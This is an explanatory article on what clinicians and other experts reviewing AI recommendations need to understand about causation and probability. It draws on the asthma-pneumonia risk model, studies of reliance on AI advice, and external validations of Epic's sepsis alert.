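# Training clinicians and other experts to review AI recommendations: the causal and uncertainty reasoning they need

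## What it means to review an AI recommendation

Reviewing an AI recommendation means deciding whether to follow it in a particular case. The reviewer is the domain expert who makes that decision, such as an intensive care doctor when software suggests how much fluid to give a patient with sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), or a loan officer when a credit model recommends turning an applicant down. Both can choose to do something else, and both are responsible for the result. An override is a reviewer's decision not to follow the recommendation, whether the recommendation was right or wrong.

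Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) observe in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that researchers and policymakers have often called for a human in the loop in high-stakes decisions, on the assumption that this person can correct the system's failures. EU law now expects some reviewers to be able to do so. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, describes clinicians as moving from decision-maker to AI reviewer, and warns that people are not always effective or consistent in the new role. Anyone training doctors, social workers or engineers for this role needs to know what reviewers must understand, especially about cause and probability, to catch the system's errors.

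### What the reviewer sees

A mark on an image is, in principle, the easiest kind of advice to check. When software flags a possible cancer on a chest radiograph, the radiologist can look at the same spot and judge it herself.

A risk score is harder to review because one patient's outcome cannot show whether a 20% risk of sepsis was right. The reviewer needs to know how the score has performed over many patients. One measure is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. About 20% of cases given a 20% risk should turn out positive. If the score triggers alerts, the reviewer also needs to know the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true. That share depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the condition is in the patient's group.

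A treatment recommendation implies that the treatment will cause this patient to do better than another treatment would. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested a system that finds the 100 most similar episodes in the records of past intensive-care patients, groups them by the treatment given, and recommends the treatment with the lowest share of hospital deaths. If doctors had tended to give one drug to patients who looked worse in ways the records missed, more of those patients would have died, and the drug would look harmful even if it helped. This is confounding, which means that two things are linked because something else influences both, rather than because one causes the other. A reviewer who knows how the system works can ask about confounding, but nothing on the screen would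 prompt her to.

Large language models can also give recommendations as free text, such as a drafted message to a patient or a diagnosis with reasons. Those reasons can themselves cause harm. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes research in which fluent explanations of wrong AI advice were associated with a fall of about 21% in diagnostic accuracy, although physicians' accuracy held steady under the same conditions.

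### Four outcomes and the accuracy they add up to

In a yes/no task the advice is right or wrong, and the reviewer follows or overrides it.

| | Reviewer follows | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **AI advice is right** | Correct decision | Error (under-reliance) |
| **AI advice is wrong** | Error (over-reliance) | Correct decision (corrective override) |

Over-reliance is following AI advice that is wrong, a tendency researchers often call automation bias. Under-reliance is rejecting or discounting advice that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, distinguishes reliance, which is what a person does in a given case, from trust, which is an attitude towards the system. A doctor may distrust a system and still follow it because the waiting room is full. Catching errors depends on discrimination, which means following right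 advice more often than wrong advice, not on how much the reviewer trusts the AI overall.

The table shows what happened but not why. If a radiologist would have called the scan clear anyway, the AI's "clear" may have had no influence on her. According to *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), researchers can't infer reliance from a person's final answer when their first answer already matched the AI's. Most experimenters therefore ask for an unaided answer before showing the advice, as 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review did. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer to study people who see the advice from the start, because much real work has no unaided first step and people who answer first may cling to their initial guess.

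The four outcomes add up to a simple formula. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *f* the rate at which the reviewer overrides right advice, and *h* the rate at which she overrides wrong advice. The AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and the reviewer leaves a fraction 1 − *f* of those answers alone, which gives *a*(1 − *f*) correct decisions. It is wrong in the remaining 1 − *a*. A yes/no question has only one other answer, so every override there produces a correct decision, which adds (1 − *a*)*h*. Hence:

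accuracy after review = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*

Schoeffer and colleagues give the same sum in other notation, as correct adherence plus correct overrides. Accuracy without a reviewer would be *a*, so review changes accuracy by (1 − *a*)*h* − *af*. Review helps only if (1 − *a*)*h* exceeds *af*, meaning that the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces.

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a reviewer corrects 40% of its errors. In 1,000 cases, the AI gives 100 wrong answers and she corrects 40 of them. If she also overrides 5% of the 900 right answers, she introduces 45 errors, and accuracy after review is 89.5%, slightly worse than the AI alone. If she overrides only 2% of them, she introduces 18 errors, and accuracy rises to 92.2%. A reviewer who corrects the same share of errors can therefore lower or raise accuracy, depending on how often she overrides right answers.

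The condition becomes harder to meet as the AI becomes more accurate. At 90% accuracy, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice. At 99%, the ratio must exceed 99 to 1, and the reviewer who was useful in the earlier example, overriding 40% of wrong advice and 2% of right advice, would lower accuracy to 97.4%. This may partly explain why, as the trade magazine Medical Economics reports, adding a person to double-check the AI made results significantly worse where AI alone outperformed people. The magazine also points to people's tendency to override algorithmic advice even after hearing that it is more accurate, which corresponds to a high *f* in the formula. It describes this tendency as strongest among highly trained experts.

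A reviewer who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones has *f* equal to *h*. Schoeffer and colleagues show that when the AI performs better than chance, her expected accuracy rises steadily the more often she agrees with it, but never exceeds the AI's own. If an AI is right 70% of the time, a reviewer who follows 70% of its recommendations will be right 58% of the time on average if she chooses which to follow at random, 100% if she overrides only wrong ones, and 40% if she overrides only right ones. A rise in accuracy after a training course or a new display is therefore weak evidence that people have become better at review, because they may only be agreeing more often.

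The formula counts every error alike, but a missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary second scan, and a hospital might sensibly accept lower overall accuracy to avoid misses. The formula also assumes two possible answers, whereas Sivaraman and colleagues gave 228 critical care physicians 14 to 16 treatment plans to choose from in each vignette, a written case used in place of a real patient. The researchers had picked complex cases in which the system did badly, and a panel of five specialists had rated the plans beforehand. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose a best-rated plan in 56.3% of decisions, compared with the 31.8% they would have reached by always following the recommendation.

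The physicians managed this largely without accepting or rejecting the advice outright. Only about a quarter of their choices matched the recommendation exactly. When the advice was poor, many chose a plan one step away from it, typically keeping the advised fluids and changing the drugs that raise blood pressure. These neighbouring plans were among the best far more often than plans further from the advice. A hospital deciding whether to buy such a system needs to know both whether physicians improve on the AI and whether the AI improves physicians' choices. These physicians clearly improved on the AI. It is less certain that the AI improved their choices, because doctors chose a best-rated plan 56.3% of the time with it and 47.1% without it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

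### Agreeing more without judging better

An experiment on used cars shows how easily more agreement with an AI can be mistaken for better review of its advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices in online listings were reasonable or too high. The participants had some experience buying or evaluating used cars, but none were dealers. Three automotive experts had determined the correct answers. A language model, GPT-5.1, gave advice on each listing, and the researchers chose the listings so that its advice was correct for exactly 75% of them.

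Some participants saw only the model's overall verdict. Others also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs alone and from the technical specifications alone, a short explanation, or all of these. The table gives the result for each display. The last column shows what the authors call appropriate reliance, which in a yes/no task equals final accuracy.

| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Appropriate reliance |
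|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Plus separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Plus explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Plus both | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Participants did better with the richer displays, as the last column shows, because they agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. Corrective overrides fell from 43.8% of the AI's errors with the plainest display to 35.4% with the richest. Participants' ability to tell right advice from wrong barely changed. With the plainest display they followed 67.8% of right advice and 56.2% of wrong advice, a gap of 11.6 percentage points, and with the richest they followed 77.4% and 64.6%, a gap of 12.8. Every group also did worse than the AI would have done alone. When the AI is 75% accurate, a reviewer improves on it only by overriding wrong advice more than three times as often as right advice, and no group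 did so even twice as often.

The evidence that corrective overrides fell is somewhat uncertain. Across the four displays, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.218, so chance alone would produce differences that large about one time in five). When Mishra and colleagues pooled the groups to compare people who did and did not see the separate verdicts, they found a statistically significant drop from 41.9% to 35.8% (p = 0.040).

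The drop came entirely from listings where the photograph verdict and the specification verdict agreed. Showing people that agreement made them follow right advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) but cut corrective overrides from 37.5% to 25.0%. Where the two verdicts conflicted, showing the conflict changed almost nothing. The researchers had built the set so that the AI was right 75% of the time in both kinds of listing, so agreement gave no information about whether to believe it. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice, but people treated their agreement as independent confirmation. Nobody told them how often the AI was right when its verdicts agreed, and they received no feedback from which to work it out. They were also lay buyers, and professionals might have done better.

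### What a reviewer may lack

A reviewer may miss an error because they know too little about the field, reason poorly about cause and probability, or lack the time or information to check. Each problem needs a different remedy.

People who know a field are better at catching an AI's mistakes. In the car experiment, participants who knew more about cars overrode more of the wrong advice. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports an MIT study of skin-disease diagnosis in which non-experts tended to trust a language model's wrong advice, while clinicians more often recognised the mistakes. Columbia DBMI reports that medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Knowledge of the field comes from years of education and casework, so a short course on AI has to take it as given. If machines take over the casework, a profession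 has to worry about deskilling, the loss of a skill once held.

Training can do little about a reviewer's lack of time or information. AHRQ notes that people over-rely on automation most when they are hurried or overloaded. It adds that hospitals often adopt AI tools to reduce workload, so a doctor who checked every output thoroughly would lose much of the time saved. A reviewer who cannot see what data a model used, or how often it has been wrong on patients like hers, cannot work out those facts by reasoning. Training can help her recognise what information is missing and ask for it, but only her employer or the system's maker can provide it.

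Reasoning about cause and probability is the natural subject for a course, and a medical degree does not guarantee it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) presented 105 practising physicians with an invented drug for an invented disease, so that clinical knowledge could neither help nor mislead them. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI had labelled as having high or low sensitivity to the drug. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were worthless, because the drug raised the recovery rate by 50 percentage points in both groups, from 20% of untreated patients to 70% of treated ones.

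The physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They then rated the drug's effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100, at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the outcomes they saw on their screens did not support a difference. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the physicians did not notice.

Their own choices had made it harder to tell whether the drug worked, because treating 89% of 30 patients leaves about three untreated, too few to show how many would have recovered anyway. Without that number, a run of recoveries looks like the drug's effect. A physician can learn to ask how untreated patients fared before crediting a treatment, or an AI's label, with the result. On a real ward she could rarely withhold a drug to find out, so she would also need to know where else to find such a comparison and what could distort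 it.

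## A pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

Comparing treated and untreated patients in hospital records can mislead, because the records also reflect how doctors chose whom to treat. A pneumonia project in the 1990s ran into this problem. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight ways of predicting which patients would die. They wanted to identify as many patients as possible whom doctors could safely treat at home, which would cost less and usually be more comfortable.

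Their data covered 14,199 adults discharged from 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988, with 46 facts about each, including age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. About 11% died. All eight models predicted well. Of the roughly 30% of patients each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died.

All of these patients were in hospital, so the records could not show how they would have fared at home. Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home.

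*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that produced simple if-then rules, one of which gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of an AAAS talk about the project, the researchers asked the project's doctors, who considered asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real, though, because most patients with asthma had probably gone straight into hospital, and possibly into intensive care.

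Caruana and colleagues give the same explanation without the "probably". They say intensive care worked so well that asthma patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general. That is plausible, but it can't be checked from the 46 variables alone, because none of them recorded whether a patient went to intensive care.

### How asthma came to look protective

A causal diagram, a drawing of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, helps to separate what asthma does to patients from what doctors do about it. In this case, three routes lead from asthma to death:

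- asthma → death. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.
- asthma → intensive care → death. Doctors worry about asthma patients and treat them aggressively, which makes death less likely.
- asthma → earlier treatment → death. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, a set of lecture slides, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner, which also makes death less likely.

The records show only the combined result. If the two protective routes outweigh the dangerous one, patients with asthma die less often than others, and any model trained to predict death will rate them as lower risk.

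In an invented example, every pneumonia patient with asthma gets intensive care, and 80 in 1,000 die. Without intensive care, 200 in 1,000 would die. Pneumonia patients without asthma get ordinary hospital care, and 100 in 1,000 die. A model trained on these records will correctly estimate the risk of death as 8% for asthma patients and 10% for the others.

Suppose a hospital withholds intensive care from asthma patients because of the 8% figure, and deaths among them rise from 80 to 200 per 1,000, an extra 120. If reviewers override the recommendation for half of these patients, there are still 60 extra deaths per 1,000. A reviewer who checked the 8% against past records would find it accurate.

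Using the same records to estimate how much intensive care helps introduces confounding, because asthma affects both who gets intensive care and who dies. Of every 1,000 patients, 80 died among those who got intensive care and 100 among those who did not, so intensive care seems to prevent 20 deaths per 1,000. For patients with asthma, it actually prevents 120 per 1,000. If 110 per 1,000 of them had died in intensive care instead of 80, it would have looked harmful while still preventing 90 deaths per 1,000.

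### Why the researchers did not simply fix the rule

The most accurate models on the project were neural networks, whose workings are hard to inspect. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each fact about the patient. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

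The team nevertheless chose logistic regression for use on patients. They assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and knew ways to remove it, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as an example. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a neural network might learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend sending them home. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could see the negative weight on asthma and change it.

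The worry was reasonable. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed data from the 14,199 patients using a newer kind of model that graphs each variable's contribution separately. They found the asthma pattern again, and also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death, which the original team had missed. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but said that this needed further investigation.

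Even a visible fault can be hard to repair. Setting the asthma weight to zero would make the model treat asthma patients like everyone else. In the invented example, that would raise their predicted risk from 8% to about 10%, still only half of the 20% they would face without intensive care. Nobody could estimate that 20% from the records, because every asthma patient in the example received intensive care. It has to come from medical knowledge or other data.

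### Predicting an outcome and choosing a treatment

The pneumonia model estimated patients' risk under usual treatment. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) points out that an ordinary outcome model predicts the chance of an outcome assuming that doctors will keep treating patients as before. A doctor who uses the prediction to change treatment breaks that assumption. Neither a larger dataset nor a more flexible algorithm solves this problem.

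To choose between treatments, a doctor needs a separate risk prediction for each one, such as 8% with intensive care and 20% without. The difference is the treatment effect. Researchers call making these separate predictions "prediction under intervention", and it requires more from the data than ordinary prediction does. Either chance must have decided who got which treatment, as in a randomised trial, or the researchers must account for everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Specialised methods can sometimes handle a missing variable, but they require further assumptions.

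The wording of a risk score often doesn't make clear which risk it estimates. Prosepe, Groenwold and colleagues (2022) showed this in *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models*, using data on 22,251 Covid-19 patients in Dutch hospitals. They estimated four versions of the 28-day risk for the same patient, a 75-year-old man with two other medical conditions.

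| What the risk refers to | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Death, with intensive care used as usual | 40% |
| Death or admission to intensive care | 46% |
| Death before any admission to intensive care | 33% |
| Death if nobody were ever admitted to intensive care | 39% |

A doctor deciding whether the man needs intensive care would want the last of these estimates, but it is the least reliable. Removing intensive care should raise the risk above 40%, yet the estimate was slightly lower. Prosepe and colleagues blame confounding, because their data lacked important facts such as patients' oxygen levels. Without those facts, they got the wrong answer even though they had asked the right causal question.

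They also reviewed 33 published papers on Covid-19 prediction models. In 21 of them, the authors recommended using the model to decide whether to start treatment, although their analysis did not suit that purpose. So the confusion was common among model builders, and a reviewer who assumes a published score fits its advertised use will often be wrong.

### Accurate models that cause harm

The asthma fault would at least become visible once a hospital acted on it. In the invented example, patients rated at 8% risk would die at a rate of 20%, twice the rate of patients rated as higher risk. Other harmful models can look better after a hospital starts using them.

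van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, illustrate this with a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life. The centre decides to keep the treatment for patients likely to live longest, since they have the most time to benefit from it. A model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, which means that the centre has withdrawn it from the patients it helped.

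Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive six months. The model ranks the slow-growing group higher, and its AUC for survival is 0.60. After the centre stops treating the fast-growing group, only 20 of them survive, while the slow-growing group still has 60 survivors. The AUC rises to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart, even though 20 more people have died.

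Statisticians call the ability to rank patients in this way discrimination. It belongs to the model, and differs from a reviewer's ability to tell right advice from wrong. van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when good discrimination can survive harm, using a deliberately simple setting with one treatment, a yes/no outcome and a single feature that divides patients into two groups. They assume that:

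- before the model arrived, doctors treated either everyone or no one;
- afterwards, doctors treat one group and not the other;
- the mix of patients stays the same.

Only one group's treatment changes under these assumptions, so any change in AUC comes from that group. If the treatment helps both groups, four cases are possible.

| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | Change in AUC | Effect on patients |
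|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the best outlook | Everyone | Rises | Harm, because patients with a poor outlook lose treatment |
| Patients with the best outlook | No one | Rises | Benefit, because patients with a good outlook gain it |
| Patients at highest risk | Everyone | Falls | Harm, because low-risk patients lose treatment |
| Patients at highest risk | No one | Falls | Benefit, because high-risk patients gain it |

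A model's AUC can therefore rise or fall whether the model helps or harms patients. A hospital that withdrew a model because its AUC had fallen might be giving up one that had saved lives. How well the model ranked patients in the original data doesn't show whether using it helps either, because that ranking gives no information about what happens when treatment changes.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues found in simulations that harmful models could keep or improve their discrimination even when treatment effects were not extreme, sometimes gaining more than 0.1 in AUC. They also proved, in the same simple setting, that a model calibrated on past data can stay calibrated in use only if it leaves treatment unchanged or changes it only for patients whose outcomes don't depend on treatment.

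Real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, and the pneumonia patients had not all received the same care. The theorem does not cover such cases, so a reviewer should not use the table to decide whether a real model is safe or harmful. The table does give her a reason to ask how patients fared, as well as how accurate the predictions were. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of caregivers without it. Cooper and colleagues had made a similar suggestion for their pneumonia models in 1997.

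### Shortcuts and proxy outcomes

A model can also predict well by relying on something that merely accompanies the condition it is meant to detect, which researchers call a shortcut. Suppose a developer trains a model to find collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube to let the trapped air out, and the tube shows up on later X-rays. The model can score well by detecting tubes, but it will then identify patients whom doctors have already diagnosed and may miss untreated patients who still need a diagnosis.

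*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a real model with a similar weakness. Deasy and colleagues built it to predict deaths in intensive care from a large set of hospital records, and a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. The visit doesn't cause the death. Presumably families and staff call a priest when they already expect the patient to die, so the model's predictions partly reproduced a judgement they had already made. The predictions could also go wrong if visiting habits changed.

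A reviewer can look for shortcuts by checking when each piece of information entered the record. For example, Cooper and colleagues used the most abnormal findings from a pneumonia patient's first 48 hours in hospital, but a doctor has to decide whether to admit the patient before those hours have passed.

A different fault arises when a model is trained on a proxy outcome, which it may predict accurately even though the proxy is a poor substitute for what the user cares about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help. The developers had trained it to predict healthcare costs, reasoning that sicker patients cost more. But less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients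 with the same score. A reviewer who read the score as a measure of need would pass over some of the people who needed help most.

The pneumonia project used a milder proxy. Cooper and colleagues counted patients as alive if they were discharged or transferred from the hospital, even if they died at home the following week. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, advises them to ask what a model predicted and how its developers defined that outcome, which clinicians cannot learn by examining the patient.

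### Whether explanations expose the fault

The project's doctors could question the asthma rule because the program had produced it in plain words. Modern image models don't produce such rules, so developers often add explanations, such as heat maps highlighting the parts of a scan that most influenced a prediction. Lopes, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025) caution in *Unveiling the Algorithm* that these maps can be noisy. The researcher Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, that regulatory guidance had suggested explanations could reduce the harm from biased models, but that nobody had established whether they did.

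In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on hospital clinicians in 13 US states. Each clinician received nine vignettes (AuntMinnie, *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*). The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see AI predictions with or without image explanations, and each clinician saw six predictions (AHRQ PSNet summary, 2024). Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased.

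Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above baseline when they used the standard model with its explanations, but fell 11.3 points with the biased models. Patient Safety Learning (2023), in another summary of the same title, reports that the explanations did not prevent this decline.

The researchers' university, the University of Michigan, says in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the images highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To use this clue, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted feature was irrelevant to the diagnosis, conclude that the prediction was worthless for this patient, and go back to her own reading of the case. The doctors on the pneumonia project had an easier job because they were considering one surprising sentence in a meeting, after the researchers had told them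 it looked odd.

The experiment used written cases, and clinicians might look harder when a real patient is at stake. It also did not test whether a course on shortcuts would have helped them read the images. It is reasonable to hope that such training would help, but showing clinicians the evidence of a fault was clearly not enough.

A later test suggests that image explanations add little even when the AI is not deliberately biased. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when an image explanation was added to the prediction. The last gain was not statistically significant. These figures measure overall accuracy, so they do not show whether the surgeons caught more of the AI's mistakes. The review rated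 this experiment among the more reliable ones it found, and judged only eight studies (15.7%) to have a low risk of bias.

### When a non-causal prediction is good enough

Some researchers think warnings like these have gone too far. In *Precision psychiatry*, Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) reply to an article claiming that non-causal prediction models may be futile or even harmful. They object that a prediction model exists to estimate a person's chance of an outcome, which doesn't require identifying causes. Patients want to know their prognosis, researchers want to find high-risk people for trials, and clinics can offer extra help to people with high scores, using treatments already known to work on average.

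One example is OxMIV, a tool that estimates the risk that a person with severe mental illness will commit a violent offence within a year. A high score can prompt a clinician to assess the person further, treat substance misuse or arrange more frequent visits. The score describes risk under current care, which is what the clinician needs to find people for whom that care may not be enough.

The objection is correct about prognosis. In the invented example, 8% is the right figure to give an asthma patient who is about to receive intensive care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, likewise says that the pneumonia model would serve a health insurer well but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide treatment. An insurer wants to predict what will happen under usual care and doesn't plan to change that care.

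The argument is also fairly strong when a high score only adds care. An asthma patient with a misleadingly low score would miss the extra help but keep the intensive care she already gets. The pneumonia project was riskier because it aimed to use low scores to take hospital care away. OxMIV could create the same problem if a clinic responded to a low score by reducing the support that was keeping the person's risk low. The claim that a treatment works on average is not always enough, because its effect may depend on the same feature that produces the score, as with radiotherapy in the tumour example.

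Seyedsalehi and colleagues agree that choosing between treatments requires causal methods. They add that these methods rest on assumptions nobody can fully test, since researchers can never be sure they have measured every confounder. The predictions are also hard to check, because researchers can observe each patient's outcome only under the treatment she received. A reviewer should therefore be as ready to question a model labelled "causal" as an ordinary risk score.

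### Causal questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can use six questions to check for the faults described above. She can answer some of them from her knowledge of the patient and the field, but for others she needs the model's published papers and whatever the manufacturer discloses.

| Question | Where to find the answer |
|---|---|
| What outcome did the model predict, and is it the one that matters for this decision? | Documentation |
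| What treatment did the patients in the training data receive? | Documentation |
| Could any input reflect a treatment already given, or a colleague's suspicion? | Documentation for the list of inputs; bedside for whether it applies to this patient |
| Will acting on the score give this patient more care than usual, or less? | Bedside |
| Do patients like this one do well because of the care that the score would take away? | Bedside for the suspicion; trials or other data for the size of the effect |
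| Has anyone compared the outcomes of patients whose clinicians did and did not have the model? | Documentation or published trials |

A doctor who knew how hospitals treat asthma could have warned that the pneumonia model was wrong to rate asthma patients as low risk, even without training in machine learning, if someone had shown her that rule. But she could not have learned from examining a patient that every case in the data came from a hospital, or that deaths after discharge were not counted. The 1997 paper reported both facts.

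Documentation often omits the treatments patients received after the point of prediction. Of the 33 Covid-19 papers that Prosepe and colleagues reviewed, 13 did not mention them. A reviewer who cannot find out how past patients were treated may still be able to use a score as a rough forecast under usual care, but a low score does not give her a good reason to withhold care.

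## A hospital sepsis alert and what its probabilities meant

A score that prompts extra care is safer than one that leads doctors to withhold care, but it can still waste their time or falsely reassure them. The Epic Sepsis Model could do both. Epic Systems, whose electronic records many US hospitals use, released the model in 2018. It calculates a score for each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

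In 2021, Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the first version, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. According to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), they examined 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019 and found sepsis in 2,552 of them, or about 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

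Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's health policy institute (IHPI), Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains why his team's figure was lower. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. He said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one.

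The difference matters because a model can predict "sepsis that a doctor has noticed" by picking up signs that a doctor has noticed it. HealthITAnalytics reports a later study in which the model's accuracy fell to about 53% when researchers used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, who worked on that study, suspected that some of the model's inputs encoded "clinician suspicion". This is the same kind of shortcut as detecting a collapsed lung from the chest tube used to treat it.

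### Counting alerts in 1,000 admissions

The 2021 results are easier to understand as counts, so the table converts the percentages in HealthDay's report and Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) into round numbers per 1,000 admissions. An alert means the patient's score reached 6, a threshold within Epic's recommended range.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
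| **Alert** | 22 | 158 | 180 |
| **No alert** | 44 | 776 | 820 |
| **Total** | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Four quantities follow from these counts:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis who trigger an alert: 22 of 66, or 33%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who trigger no alert: 776 of 934, or 83%.
- The base rate of sepsis is 66 in 1,000, or 6.6%.
- The positive predictive value is 22 true alerts out of 180, or 12%.

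Sensitivity and positive predictive value are fractions with the same numerator, the 22 patients, but different denominators. A doctor who hears that the model catches a third of sepsis cases may assume that a third of its alerts are correct, when only about one in eight is.

Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of all patients, 12% of those with an alert, and 5.4% (44 of 820) of those without one. An alert therefore meant roughly double the average risk. Its absence gave little reassurance, because about 95% of patients without an alert were free of sepsis, compared with 93% of all patients.

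Many of the true alerts also came too late to be much help. Dai and Pratte (2021), in *External validation shows Epic Sepsis Model is a poor predictor of sepsis*, report that the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or about 5 per 1,000 admissions. A hospital would therefore have had to handle 180 alerts to find 5 patients whose treatment was late.

### The same alert where sepsis is rarer

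Suppose a hospital switches on the same alert in a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, and that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The model catches 3 of the 10. It also flags 17% of the other 990, which makes 168 false alerts. Only about 2% of alerts are now true. The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

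Epic's separate sepsis model for children shows the effect of a low base rate. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* describes a study of 166,943 emergency visits, of which 189, or about one in 900, involved sepsis. The alerts were informative, since a child with an alert was more than 20 times as likely to have sepsis as the average child in the study, but sepsis was so rare that only 3% of alerts were true.

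The positive predictive value also depends on how long after an alert sepsis can appear and still count. In the 2021 study, staff needed to evaluate about 8 patients with alerts to find one who would develop sepsis at some point in the stay. Patient Safety Solutions reports that the number would be 109 if staff reassessed patients at every high score, looking for sepsis in the next four hours.

### How the model has fared since

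Version 1 did poorly in other hospitals too. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. Over the whole hospital stay, 31% of alerts went to patients who had sepsis, but half of those alerts came after sepsis had begun. The share fell to 7.6% when the researchers counted only sepsis in the six hours after an alert.

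Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, where it outperformed version 1. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. In each system, the researchers set the threshold so that the model would catch 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed.

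| Health system | Base rate of sepsis | AUC | Score needed for 60% sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

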